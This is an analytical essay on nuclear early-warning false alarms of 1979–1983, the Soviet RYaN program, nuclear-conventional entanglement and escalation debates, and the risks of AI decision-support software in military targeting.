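Each shortcut depends on an assumption. Engineers can replay old sensor recordings through new software, but the recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred. Running ten copies of the software side by side would not cut 820 years to 82, because all ten would be monitoring the same sky. Testing each component separately and multiplying the failure rates works only if the components fail independently. The system must also stay the same throughout the count. NORAD's warnings relied on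 84 computers running more than ten million software instructions, according to GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress. Any significant change to such a system weakens the evidence from its earlier clean days.

The rule of three also shows how little we can learn about the base rate from history. About 28,000 days have passed since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949 without a nuclear attack between the superpowers. If every day had carried the same risk, that record would put the risk below roughly one in 9,400 a day. This limit is over a hundred times the base rate in the example. The record is consistent with both rates, but the probability that the same detector's alarm means an attack would be 9 percent at the example's rate and 91 percent at the limit.

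### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Hart and Goldwater used NORAD's records to count its warning conferences from January 1979 to June 1980. These conferences had three levels. At the first, duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about launches that might have threatened North America. Four events went on to the second level, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. None reached the third, which would have included the president.

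Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about one every 137 days. If the chance of an attack was one in a million a day, the chance that a given conference reflected a real attack was about one in 7,300, so officers had good reason to doubt an alarm before they checked anything. In a crisis with a one-in-a-thousand daily risk, that chance would have been about 12 percent, and officers would have found the alarm much harder to doubt.

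The most alarming of the four came on 9 November 1979, when screens in NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile raid. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), by the White House military aide William Odom, attached a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter the Pentagon's explanation. A simulated attack, used for testing, had got into the live display. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), the bomber and missile headquarters, noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data straight from the sensors. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected none, and the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The conference declared the alarm false in under six minutes.

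According to Brown, nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. But the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Sources conflict on how quickly NORAD recognised the mistake. Its officers told a senator they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown and the officers both had reason to reassure their audience, so the six-minute figure deserves some caution.

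The investigation never fully explained the fault. NORAD could not reproduce it, and its commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The command had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate $16 million test site. The need for simulation had created the danger, since a warning system that never sees real attacks can be tested only with simulated ones. A similar but smaller incident occurred on 5 March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that during a test at a radar site not yet in service, the system matched one simulated target to a real one, and NORAD called a display conference.

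The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m., when a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screens began to show submarine-launched missiles too.

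Hart and Goldwater describe three clues that convinced the command posts within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the attack data differed between command posts. The fault was in a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD continually sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error.

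When NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, the false warning reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers could not make the suspected chip fail in later tests, which surprised Carter, who marked Brown's report with an exclamation mark. NORAD changed the message format, added error checks and installed a display of outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

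One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night. His aide first reported 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this episode to November 1979, following a memoir by Robert Gates, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980.

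Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the machines' errors. But GAO testified a few years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions can be accurate, because starting bomber engines is a step towards war that can be reversed. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome also depended partly on timing. If a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation had coincided with the false data, officers might have launched the bombers.

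People judged the alarms correctly in both years, but they relied on a comparison between two sets of data that a computer could have made faster. The cases are therefore better evidence for the value of independent sources of information than for any special human ability. They also do not show whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it, a question Hart and Goldwater raised.

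The alarm of March 1980 came from a real launch and involved no fault. The Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the early track of one was consistent with an impact in North America. A White House memo published by the National Security Archive says the area of possible impact included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, when the tracks showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Russia's Pacific coast. Only more time could show this. GAO warned that this kind of alarm could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

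### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. Computers there analysed data from new satellites that monitored American missile fields. They reported one launch, then four more. The system rated the first warning as highly reliable, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025).

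Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the geometry and found that the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm went off. They think that high clouds above Malmstrom reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like hot exhaust gas. They call this a guess, since nobody has confirmed that the clouds were there. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb background light, but near the autumn equinox that angle let the sun line up with the clouds and the satellite. The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year, so the operators had little experience of such conditions.

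Petrov decided the alarm was false and told his superiors so. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, he had no confirmation from radar, and he knew the system was new. His reasoning about the five missiles is another application of Bayes' rule. If an alarm in that tense year had an even chance of being real, seeing five missiles would lower the probability of an attack from 50 percent to about 2 percent, assuming that only one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles and half of all false alarms would show so few. These figures are illustrative, and Petrov himself felt far less certain, later recalling the decision as 50/50 (Los Angeles Times, *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, 2015).

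The satellite data indicated five missiles, but Petrov's interpretation came from a belief about American strategy. That belief was reasonable but could have been wrong. An enemy who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger attack might have started with a few missiles, and an officer who reasoned as Petrov did would have dismissed them. Programmers could have written his rule into the software, which would have applied it more consistently but would also have dismissed a small first strike.

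Pavel Podvig disputes the many accounts that say Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He had called the incident "all but disastrous" in the article with Forden and Postol, but 25 years later he told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on that information. Alerts went up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could neither stop nor authorise a launch. Soviet procedure required several confirmations, and in Podvig's account the final order would have come only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. False alarms were also fairly common, and the military had procedures for checking them. Podvig still thinks that Petrov showed courage in contradicting a computer system that his superiors were fiercely proud of. His view that nobody would have launched assumes that the leadership would have followed its procedure under extreme pressure, which the incident did not test.

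The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup. Because the two satellites watched from very different angles, at least one would always be free of reflections. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such events, and by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of recordings of natural phenomena. A classifier could learn a great deal about sunlight and clouds from those recordings, but it would have had hardly any of them in September 1983.

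### RYaN and the attempt to predict an attack

While Petrov's satellites looked for missiles already in flight, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was trying to detect an attack before it began. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, described its main objective from 1981 as "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The program became known as RYaN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. It included a computer model, which Ars Technica's *WarGames for real* (2015) describes using an American intelligence report from 1990.

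A model of this kind gives each indicator a weight and adds up the weights of the indicators that are present. A higher total means a greater danger of attack. A statistician would normally find the weights by comparing the periods before attacks with other periods. There are no nuclear attacks to compare, so the weights could come only from analysts' judgement or from analogies with other kinds of war. The total then expresses the analysts' opinions as a number, which may make them look more objective than they are.

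Tracking many indicators also produces coincidences. An analyst might track 20 signs of war preparation, such as lights on late in a defence ministry, each of which appears by chance on one day in 20. If the signs are independent, five or more will appear on the same day about once a year, even when no one is preparing for war. Real indicators are not independent. A military exercise can set off many of them at once because it rehearses what forces would do in a war. In November 1983, some Soviet officials feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise that practised the use of nuclear weapons, was cover for a real first strike.

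Andropov's instruction had a similar effect. An organisation that must above all avoid missing an attack will accept many false alarms, and its officers have little reason to withhold doubtful reports. Responding to an alarm can also create new indicators. The Soviet Union put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness during the exercise. If NATO had responded with its own precautions, the KGB would have had more signs of preparation to report.

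Radar can confirm or refute a satellite alarm within minutes. There is no such check on a forecast of an enemy's intentions, and even hindsight may not show whether it was right. In 1984 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The 1990 report, by a board that advised the president on intelligence, reached a far more alarming conclusion. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), the board thought the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. The documents collected in Jones's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013) suggest both real fear and deliberate posturing. Because American analysts disagreed about what Soviet leaders had believed, they could hardly have labelled the episode correctly for a machine to learn from.

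The fear of a surprise attack came from the leadership, and the KGB built its collection effort around that fear. Ars Technica overstates the software's role when its headline says that the exercise nearly triggered a world war and its subtitle points to the model. The model was dangerous because it could return the leaders' own assumption to them as a computed result. A modern system could count aircraft in satellite images more reliably and compare an exercise with those of earlier years, but it would still have no past nuclear attacks from which to learn what the counts mean.

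### What better sensor fusion would solve

The best counterargument is that people have usually recognized false alarms by checking more data, and AI is good at combining data. In three of the four major false alarms reviewed in PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers held back because satellites showed no massive attack. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. She also suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures and spot sensors giving unreliable readings.

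Fusion can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose three independent sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and miss one attack in 1,000. If the system sounds an alarm only when at least two detect an attack, both error rates fall to about three in a million. The method needs only modest equipment and applies directly to several of the historical cases. Software that compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor data could have flagged the errors of 1979 and 1980 within seconds. A second viewing angle would probably have exposed the reflections of 1983. Better tracking might have narrowed the impact area sooner in March 1980.

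The calculation depends on the sensors failing independently. If a shared fault, such as an error in the fusion software, makes all of them report an attack on one day in 10,000, the false-alarm rate becomes more than thirty times higher than calculated. The chip that failed in 1980 was a fault of this kind, because it sat after the sensors, on the path that carried NORAD's results to everyone else. Officers caught the error because they had separate feeds that bypassed NORAD. A fusion system that replaced those feeds with a single combined picture would remove that check, and the risk would be greater if automation bias led officers to accept the system's output.

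Agahi accepts that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a genuine threat, which requires political and military context that the software may lack. Even perfectly independent sensors would not solve that problem. An alarm from the three-sensor system has a 25 percent chance of signaling a real attack if the daily risk of attack is one in a million, and a 99.7 percent chance if the risk is one in a thousand. In principle, engineers could build a detector so good that the political estimate of this risk hardly mattered. But for an alarm to be 99 percent reliable even at the one-in-a-million risk, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100 million days, and confirming that rate by observation would take some 820,000 years.

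## Entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces

The officers who handled the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 had to find out whether an attack was happening. In a war between nuclear-armed states, sensors may correctly detect a real attack whose purpose is still unclear. Entanglement is a major source of this uncertainty, with or without AI. For example, a government that has lost an early-warning radar to a cruise missile may not know whether the attacker wanted to help its own aircraft get through or to hide a nuclear launch.

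### What entanglement covers

*Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a volume by American, Russian and Chinese specialists, describes three dimensions of entanglement. The most visible is the dual-capable delivery system, a missile or aircraft that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Every American, Russian and Chinese aircraft with a nuclear mission is dual-capable (Acton, *Is It a Nuke?*, 2020).

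Nuclear and conventional forces can also share bases, support and networks. Russia keeps strategic bombers and missile submarines at the same bases as ordinary aircraft and ships. American early-warning satellites are dual-use because they would warn of a nuclear attack and also alert the defences that shoot down conventional missiles.

The remaining dimension is the threat that non-nuclear weapons pose to nuclear forces and NC3. Precision missiles can destroy radars, anti-satellite weapons can blind sensors in orbit, and hackers can get into command networks. Hacking is especially easy to misread because the victim may mistake code that only collects intelligence for code meant to do damage.

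James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has analyzed the dangers in the most detail. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike on a dual-use asset meant to hamper the enemy's conventional operations that also damages its nuclear command system. He thinks such attacks are becoming more likely and more serious. Non-nuclear weapons have improved, and all three countries' plans for conventional war now include strikes on the other side's command systems. The United States also kept fewer backups after the Cold War to save money, so each loss would matter more.

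### Inadvertent, accidental and deliberate escalation

Suppose an American missile destroys a Chinese launcher carrying a nuclear weapon. If a guidance fault sent the missile off course, any escalation that follows is accidental. If American planners knew what the launcher carried and wanted to shrink China's nuclear arsenal, the escalation is deliberate. If they targeted the launcher believing it was conventional, and so didn't expect China to see a nuclear threat, the escalation is inadvertent.

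Cold War policymakers worried about accidents such as weapon malfunctions, false alarms and unauthorised acts by officers (Foreign Affairs, 2024). Electronic locks and two-person rules guard against some of these, but not against inadvertent escalation, in which crews correctly carry out a lawful order and the weapon works as designed.

### How a conventional attack could lead to nuclear use

Acton describes three mechanisms. The oldest is crisis instability, which starts when a state fears losing its nuclear forces. China and Russia have long feared a disarming American strike. They now worry that conventional weapons could carry it out, and that missile defences could intercept any surviving missiles they launched in response.

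Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, describe how this fear could lead to nuclear escalation during a conventional war. Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space, so they could help Russia attack American satellites. The United States might destroy the radars to protect those satellites. Russia would then be less able to detect a nuclear attack and might conclude that one was about to start. It might disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or threaten nuclear use. Russian leaders could intend these steps as protection, but the United States could mistake them for preparations for a first strike and respond with its own alert. In extreme circumstances, Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping.

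The same fear can arise without an attack on NC3. If American underwater drones are hunting Chinese submarines, China may be unable to tell whether the drones' targets are attack submarines or the ones that carry nuclear missiles.

*Entanglement* includes a Russian assessment that losing early-warning satellites might lead Moscow to begin the launch sequence for its land-based missiles. Under standard procedures, the launch itself would probably wait until ground radars had confirmed an attack or had themselves been destroyed. An attacker who then destroyed the radars for conventional military reasons could therefore unknowingly meet a condition for launch.

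Misinterpreted warning can affect even a country that has little fear of being disarmed. Acton's main example is the United States. Suppose China fires conventional missiles at American bases in the Pacific. American early-warning satellites detect the launches and alert regional missile defences, so China attacks the satellites to get more of its missiles through. Because the same satellites are also supposed to detect missiles aimed at American cities, officials in Washington could conclude that China was disabling the defences that protect the United States against a limited nuclear attack, and that such an attack was imminent.

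Losing the satellites would also remove evidence that could correct the mistake. Satellite data helped to correct a false alarm in 1979. Without it, officers would have to wait for ground radars, which detect missiles minutes later.

Specialists disagree on how likely such an attack is. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) argues that China and Russia would have strong incentives to strike American early-warning systems in a conventional war, and that even limited strikes could impair American monitoring of nuclear attacks. Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter of Acton and colleagues' volume, report that some Chinese experts have argued for destroying early-warning satellites. But Zhao and Li think the United States overestimates how likely China is to use anti-satellite weapons. Their Russian co-authors expect early-warning satellites to survive a non-nuclear war,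 though they say it is hard to be certain. The incentive to attack ground radars was narrower when Acton reviewed it in 2019, because only one American early-warning radar, at Fylingdales in England, was likely to play a significant part in defending against conventional ballistic missiles.

Acton's remaining mechanism is the damage-limitation window. If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to limit the damage to itself by destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible and intercepting the rest. To find mobile missiles and guide weapons to them, it would need the same sensors and networks that an enemy has reason to attack in a conventional war. As attacks disabled those systems, American leaders might fear losing this option before they needed it, even if no one believed that a nuclear attack was coming. They might respond by attacking anti-satellite weapons deep inside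 the enemy's territory, or by threatening to use nuclear weapons if the enemy kept attacking the systems.

In a preface added later, Acton rejected some readers' interpretation that the United States could disarm China or Russia. He has long argued that both countries will keep their second-strike capability for the foreseeable future and that damage limitation would almost certainly fail. He argues that the United States openly plans for it anyway, and that leaders might not understand how unlikely it is to succeed. The mechanism therefore rests on the psychological claim that leaders would take large risks during a war to preserve an option that almost certainly wouldn't work. The best evidence for this claim is the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which threatened possible nuclear use in response to attacks on NC3. The threat suggests how much American officials value these systems, but it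 is weak evidence for how they would behave, since a government can make such a threat without meaning to carry it out.

### The DF-26 and ambiguity before launch

It can also be unclear whether a missile is carrying a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China's DF-26, a mobile missile with a range of roughly 4,000 kilometres, can carry either. Arms Control Wonk's *China's DF-26* quotes a Chinese slogan for the design, "change the warhead, not the missile", and infers that crews could swap warheads in the field, even with the missile already on its launch vehicle. If so, an observer who had correctly identified a launcher as nuclear or conventional could be wrong about it a day later.

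Much of the debate about dual-capable weapons concerns missiles already in flight. Acton thinks the period before launch is more dangerous. He sorts the possible mistakes by their timing and direction:

| | Conventional weapon mistaken for nuclear (false positive) | Nuclear weapon mistaken for conventional (false negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Observer overestimates the enemy's readiness to use nuclear weapons, or underestimates its conventional strength | Observer misses a nuclear signal, or underestimates the risk of attacking |
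| After launch | Observer believes a nuclear attack is under way | Little added danger, since the nuclear explosion itself would drive escalation |

After a launch, leaders have minutes to choose, essentially, between waiting and retaliating with nuclear weapons, and most would probably wait. Before a launch, the uncertainty can last for weeks, and leaders are more likely to act because they have many milder options, such as an alert, a threat or a conventional strike. The danger before a launch also involves more countries, because any nuclear-armed state can misjudge what an opponent's aircraft and launchers are carrying. Only Russia and the United States are set up to launch on warning, though China may follow.

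In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have good conventional reasons to hunt DF-26 launchers. Suppose American forces destroy ten of them without knowing which carry nuclear warheads. If one launcher in ten carries one, the chance of hitting at least one nuclear weapon is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If one in fifty does, the chance is 18 percent for ten launchers and 45 percent for thirty. Commanders could therefore be right to judge that each launcher is probably conventional and still easily destroy nuclear weapons in a campaign based on that judgement.

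If China dispersed conventionally armed DF-26s to protect them, American officials might mistake this for a nuclear threat. The Diplomat (2020) adds that if China fired a conventional DF-26, its promise never to use nuclear weapons first might not reassure American officials, many of whom doubt it.

China's storage practices reduce both risks in peacetime. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and keeps nearly all of them apart from their launchers. In notes to the accompanying table, Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 are on missiles, some of which may be on submarines. Few if any DF-26s therefore carry nuclear weapons on an ordinary day.

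This could change quickly in a war, and other trends are making it harder to tell whether a DF-26 launch is nuclear or conventional. Kristensen and colleagues report that the DF-26 has apparently replaced the older DF-21 completely in the nuclear role. The Pentagon also believes that China is probably seeking nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, which would suit a missile as precise as the DF-26. If China had such weapons, a small nuclear strike in a regional war would be a more plausible explanation for a DF-26 launch than when it had only larger warheads.

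Intelligence services have made mistakes of this kind before. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent Cuba about eighty coastal defence cruise missiles and nuclear warheads for them. American analysts spotted the missiles but judged them conventional, so planners seriously underestimated what troops would face in an invasion. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. According to Acton, this belief helped trigger an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one. Neither error led to nuclear use, but the 1973 case shows that a false positive can contribute to escalation.

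### Attacks on entangled forces in 2024 and 2025

For decades, countries at war rarely attacked an opponent's strategic warning or nuclear-capable forces, but several such attacks then occurred within about a year.

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar building at Armavir in southern Russia, part of the network that warns Moscow of nuclear attack. A few days later, a drone flew at another early-warning radar near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine. A Ukrainian official said that Russia was using such radars to watch Ukraine's weapons, which would make the attacks incidental in Acton's sense. American officials said they were worried that Moscow might think its deterrent was under threat. They had some reason to be, because Russia's published 2020 nuclear policy allows nuclear use if an enemy attacks sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation.

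On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Some of these bombers have a nuclear role, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. One of those missiles, the Kh-101, has a nuclear version, the Kh-102 (Kristensen 2026). Russia responded to the raid with conventional missile and drone attacks.

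The conflict between India and Pakistan is the only recent case in which both sides had nuclear weapons. On 10 May 2025, India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Reports the same day said that Pakistan had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. The two countries agreed a ceasefire within hours, so it is unclear whether India would have taken the reported meeting as a nuclear threat.

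Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, collected older cases with the same outcome. Soviet pilots fought American nuclear-capable bombers over Korea, and India bombed Pakistani positions in 1999 with the type of aircraft that carries its nuclear weapons. In 1991, American aircraft wrecked Iraq's command system, yet Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

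This record rules out the claim that an attack on entangled forces automatically leads to nuclear use, but it is much weaker evidence against a moderate risk. If each of the four attacks of 2024 and 2025 (two on radars, one on bombers and one on Pakistani bases) had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance that none would lead to it would still have been 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. Even with a 50 percent risk each time, that chance would have been about 6 percent.

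These cases also carried less risk of nuclear escalation than the ones Acton worries about. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow could not mistake its drones for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. The raid on the bombers left Russia's land-based missiles and submarines untouched. India's strikes were more dangerous, but they ended within days. None of the attackers could have followed up with a disarming strike, whereas China and Russia fear that the United States might be able to. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nuclear powers have never fought a large war with each other that would test the theory.

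The cases do support the sceptics on one point. Leaders interpreted the attacks using what they knew about the attacker, which was mostly accurate. Russia, for example, knew who was attacking its bombers and why.

### How dangerous is entanglement?

Kroenig and Massa argue that the theory rests almost entirely on "use it or lose it", the idea that a state will fire its nuclear weapons before an enemy can destroy them. They call this a false dilemma. A leader who fears a disarming strike can negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or disperse missiles. All of these are better than starting a nuclear war with an opponent that can retaliate. If second-strike capabilities deter nuclear attacks in general, they should also deter attacks by a frightened state.

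Kroenig and Massa also object on practical grounds that a state will hardly be tempted to use its weapons first if it knows it can't do so in time. A bomber that flies at 1,000 kilometres an hour and is detected 100 kilometres away arrives in six minutes. In that time the defender would have to identify the aircraft, reach its leaders, make a decision and launch. Stealthy aircraft may arrive without warning.

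The six-minute calculation is persuasive for an attack already on its way, but most of Acton's argument concerns the days or weeks before one. The false dilemma is a more serious objection, and a simple model shows how it depends on two probabilities. Let q be a leader's estimate of the probability that waiting would lead to the loss of the nuclear arsenal, and s the probability that a limited nuclear strike would make the enemy stop. If losing the arsenal is as bad as nuclear war, and a strike that works does no harm, striking looks better only when s is greater than 1 − q. The leader would have to be more than 90 percent sure that the strike would work if q were 10 percent, but only just over 10 percent sure if q were 90 percent.

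Kroenig and Massa are therefore right about most situations, because q is usually low and a limited nuclear strike is a very uncertain way to stop a war. Their case is stronger if losing the arsenal is less bad than nuclear war. If it is half as bad, s would have to exceed 55 percent even when q is 90 percent. But entanglement is dangerous because it raises q. Conventional attacks on radars, command posts and dual-capable missiles can convince a leader that a disarming strike is under way even when the attacker doesn't intend one. Talmadge (2017) argues in *Would China Go Nuclear?* that Chinese leaders could reasonably reach that conclusion in a conventional war with the United States, and might then see limited nuclear use as their "least-bad" response.

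Kroenig and Massa answer that a state with vulnerable forces could not credibly threaten a limited strike, since the United States could absorb it and respond with a disarming attack. But they concede that Russia can credibly threaten limited nuclear war because its forces would survive. *Entanglement* describes a similar Russian scenario, in which Moscow uses a few nuclear weapons early to halt a conventional air campaign.

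The two sides are also partly arguing about different outcomes. Kroenig and Massa ask whether a leader would rationally choose to launch, while Acton is equally concerned with the steps before that choice. Kroenig and Massa treat dispersing missiles, alerting bombers and making veiled threats as safe alternatives to nuclear war, but in Acton's account these moves feed the spiral. Whether they calm a crisis or make it worse depends on how the opponent interprets them. Misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window don't rely on "use it or lose it" at all, because the United States has a secure arsenal in both. Kroenig and Massa say it would be rash for an American president facing ambiguous Russian or Chinese forces to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Acton would agree, but his account requires only that the president escalate in some other way.

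The sceptics have a better case on why states mix their forces. In *Entanglement*, Russian contributors say that Moscow put nuclear and conventional forces on the same bases for economic and administrative reasons, not to shield one with the other. Zhao and Li say that China did not mix its forces for protection either, but later found that mixing helps protect the conventional ones and is now reluctant to separate them. Acton reports that China appeared to keep nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, though pressure to end the practice may have been growing. David Logan's research on China's missile forces, which he summarised for The China Story, found the risks less acute than other analysts had feared, but real and likely to change. He also found that American and Chinese strategists see those risks very differently, which makes misreading more likely even if neither side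 intends ambiguity.

Ambiguity might prevent attacks as well as cause mistakes. If destroying a DF-26 could mean destroying a nuclear weapon, an American commander has a reason to leave it alone. Mahnken and Evans (2019) describe ambiguity as a way to convince American leaders that the risk of unintended escalation is too great. Kroenig and Massa add that dual-capable missiles give an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike less likely to succeed and therefore less tempting.

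Both effects are plausible, but ambiguity deters an attacker only if the attacker believes that hitting the wrong target could have nuclear consequences. Kroenig and Massa recommend that the United States keep targeting its enemies' dual-capable systems "with little fear of inadvertent nuclear escalation". An American government that accepted their main argument would lose much of its reason for restraint. If the Chinese government had counted on American caution, it could then find its missiles under attack and conclude that Washington had knowingly accepted the risk of nuclear war.

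Acton and colleagues see a related danger in the belief that inadvertent escalation is unlikely, a belief they find common in Moscow and Beijing. Leaders who think escalation is always deliberate will take fewer precautions in peacetime and, in wartime, will be more inclined to read an attack on a radar as a calculated nuclear move.

China's arsenal has also changed since Kroenig and Massa's paper and Logan's. The reassuring case relies heavily on China keeping its warheads in storage under tight political control. Kristensen and colleagues still think it does, and they say Xi Jinping's purge of missile force commanders makes him unlikely to hand warheads over to the force in normal times. But they can match the Pentagon's estimate of the stockpile only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new silos, whose missiles China is still fielding. The Pentagon expects China to have more than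 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. The more nuclear warheads China keeps on its missiles, the less safely an attacker can assume that a launcher it destroys was carrying a conventional weapon.

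## AI judgement when nuclear and conventional forces are mixed

China, Russia and the United States are installing AI decision-support systems in their conventional command networks, according to the Arms Control Association. In a war between nuclear-armed states, the attacker's planning software might fail to identify a target's nuclear role, and the defender's warning software might treat a conventional strike on that target as preparation for a nuclear attack.

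Suppose the defender has a large radar on its coast. The radar guides air defences against the attacker's aircraft and cruise missiles, and also watches for nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. The attacker does not intend to use nuclear weapons, but it wants to fly bombers through the area, so it destroys the radar with a cruise missile.

### What the attacker's software leaves out

An attacker's planners may have several hundred possible targets and too few missiles to hit them all. Their software scores each target by how much its destruction would help the air campaign. If a radar gets 10 points and a fighter base gets 7, the software recommends striking the radar. The ranking may be correct for the air campaign, but the programmers left out what might happen if losing the radar made the defender fear for its nuclear forces.

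Suppose that destroying the radar adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war, and that the attacker's government would count such a war as a loss of 10,000 points. The expected loss is 10 points, which cancels out the radar's value and makes the fighter base the better target. These figures are invented, and 10,000 points is probably far too low for a nuclear war, but a higher figure would strengthen the case against striking the radar.

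Estimating escalation risk is much harder than adding a term for it to a model. No past strike on warning radars or nuclear-capable bombers has led to nuclear use, so a model trained on past wars might set the risk at zero. The attacks of 2024 and 2025 are too few to justify that figure.

Escalation risk also depends on what the attacker has already destroyed. If three radars cover the same approach, the defender can still watch it after losing one, but not after losing all three. Software that scores targets one at a time would assign each radar the same escalation risk, so it could recommend the third strike as readily as the first, even though the third would give the defender much more reason for alarm.

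The software can cause this error without recommending anything. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025) divides decision-support systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict events and those that recommend actions. A descriptive system might mark the radar on a map with only an air-defence symbol. A commander who chose the target from that map would have made the decision personally, but without knowing that the radar also had a nuclear role.

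Military staff would normally vet a strike plan for its effect on the enemy's nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association accepts that software could help them assess options faster and consider more factors. It warns, however, that poor code or incomplete data could lead planners to give too little weight to escalation and unintentionally strike the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If the weapons are also partly autonomous, nobody may check for escalation risks, because the people supervising the weapons might assume that the planners had done so. The association presents this as a hypothetical scenario and cites no actual case.

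### Could software flag nuclear targets better than staff?

The same technology might prevent the attacker's error. Militaries already keep lists of places they must not strike, such as hospitals, and software can check every proposed target against a list. In a fast-moving war, staff officers may have to review hundreds of targets a day, and an officer who knows air defence well may know little about nuclear warning. Software would plausibly be more consistent because it doesn't get tired or skip entries.

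Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets have a nuclear role. If staff identify 80 percent of them, they miss four, while software that identifies 95 percent misses one. But if the software also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 980 targets, it produces 117 flags, of which only 19 are correct. The software may still be worth using, since reviewing 117 targets is much easier than reviewing 1,000, but not if planners get used to dismissing its flags.

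The harder problem is getting the data. For the coastal radar, the software would need to know:

- that the radar feeds the defender's nuclear warning system, and how recently anyone confirmed this;
- which other sensors cover the same approach, and which of them still work;
- how much the defender uses the radar against conventional attacks;
- how the defender's leaders would interpret its loss, given their doctrine and their fears at the time.

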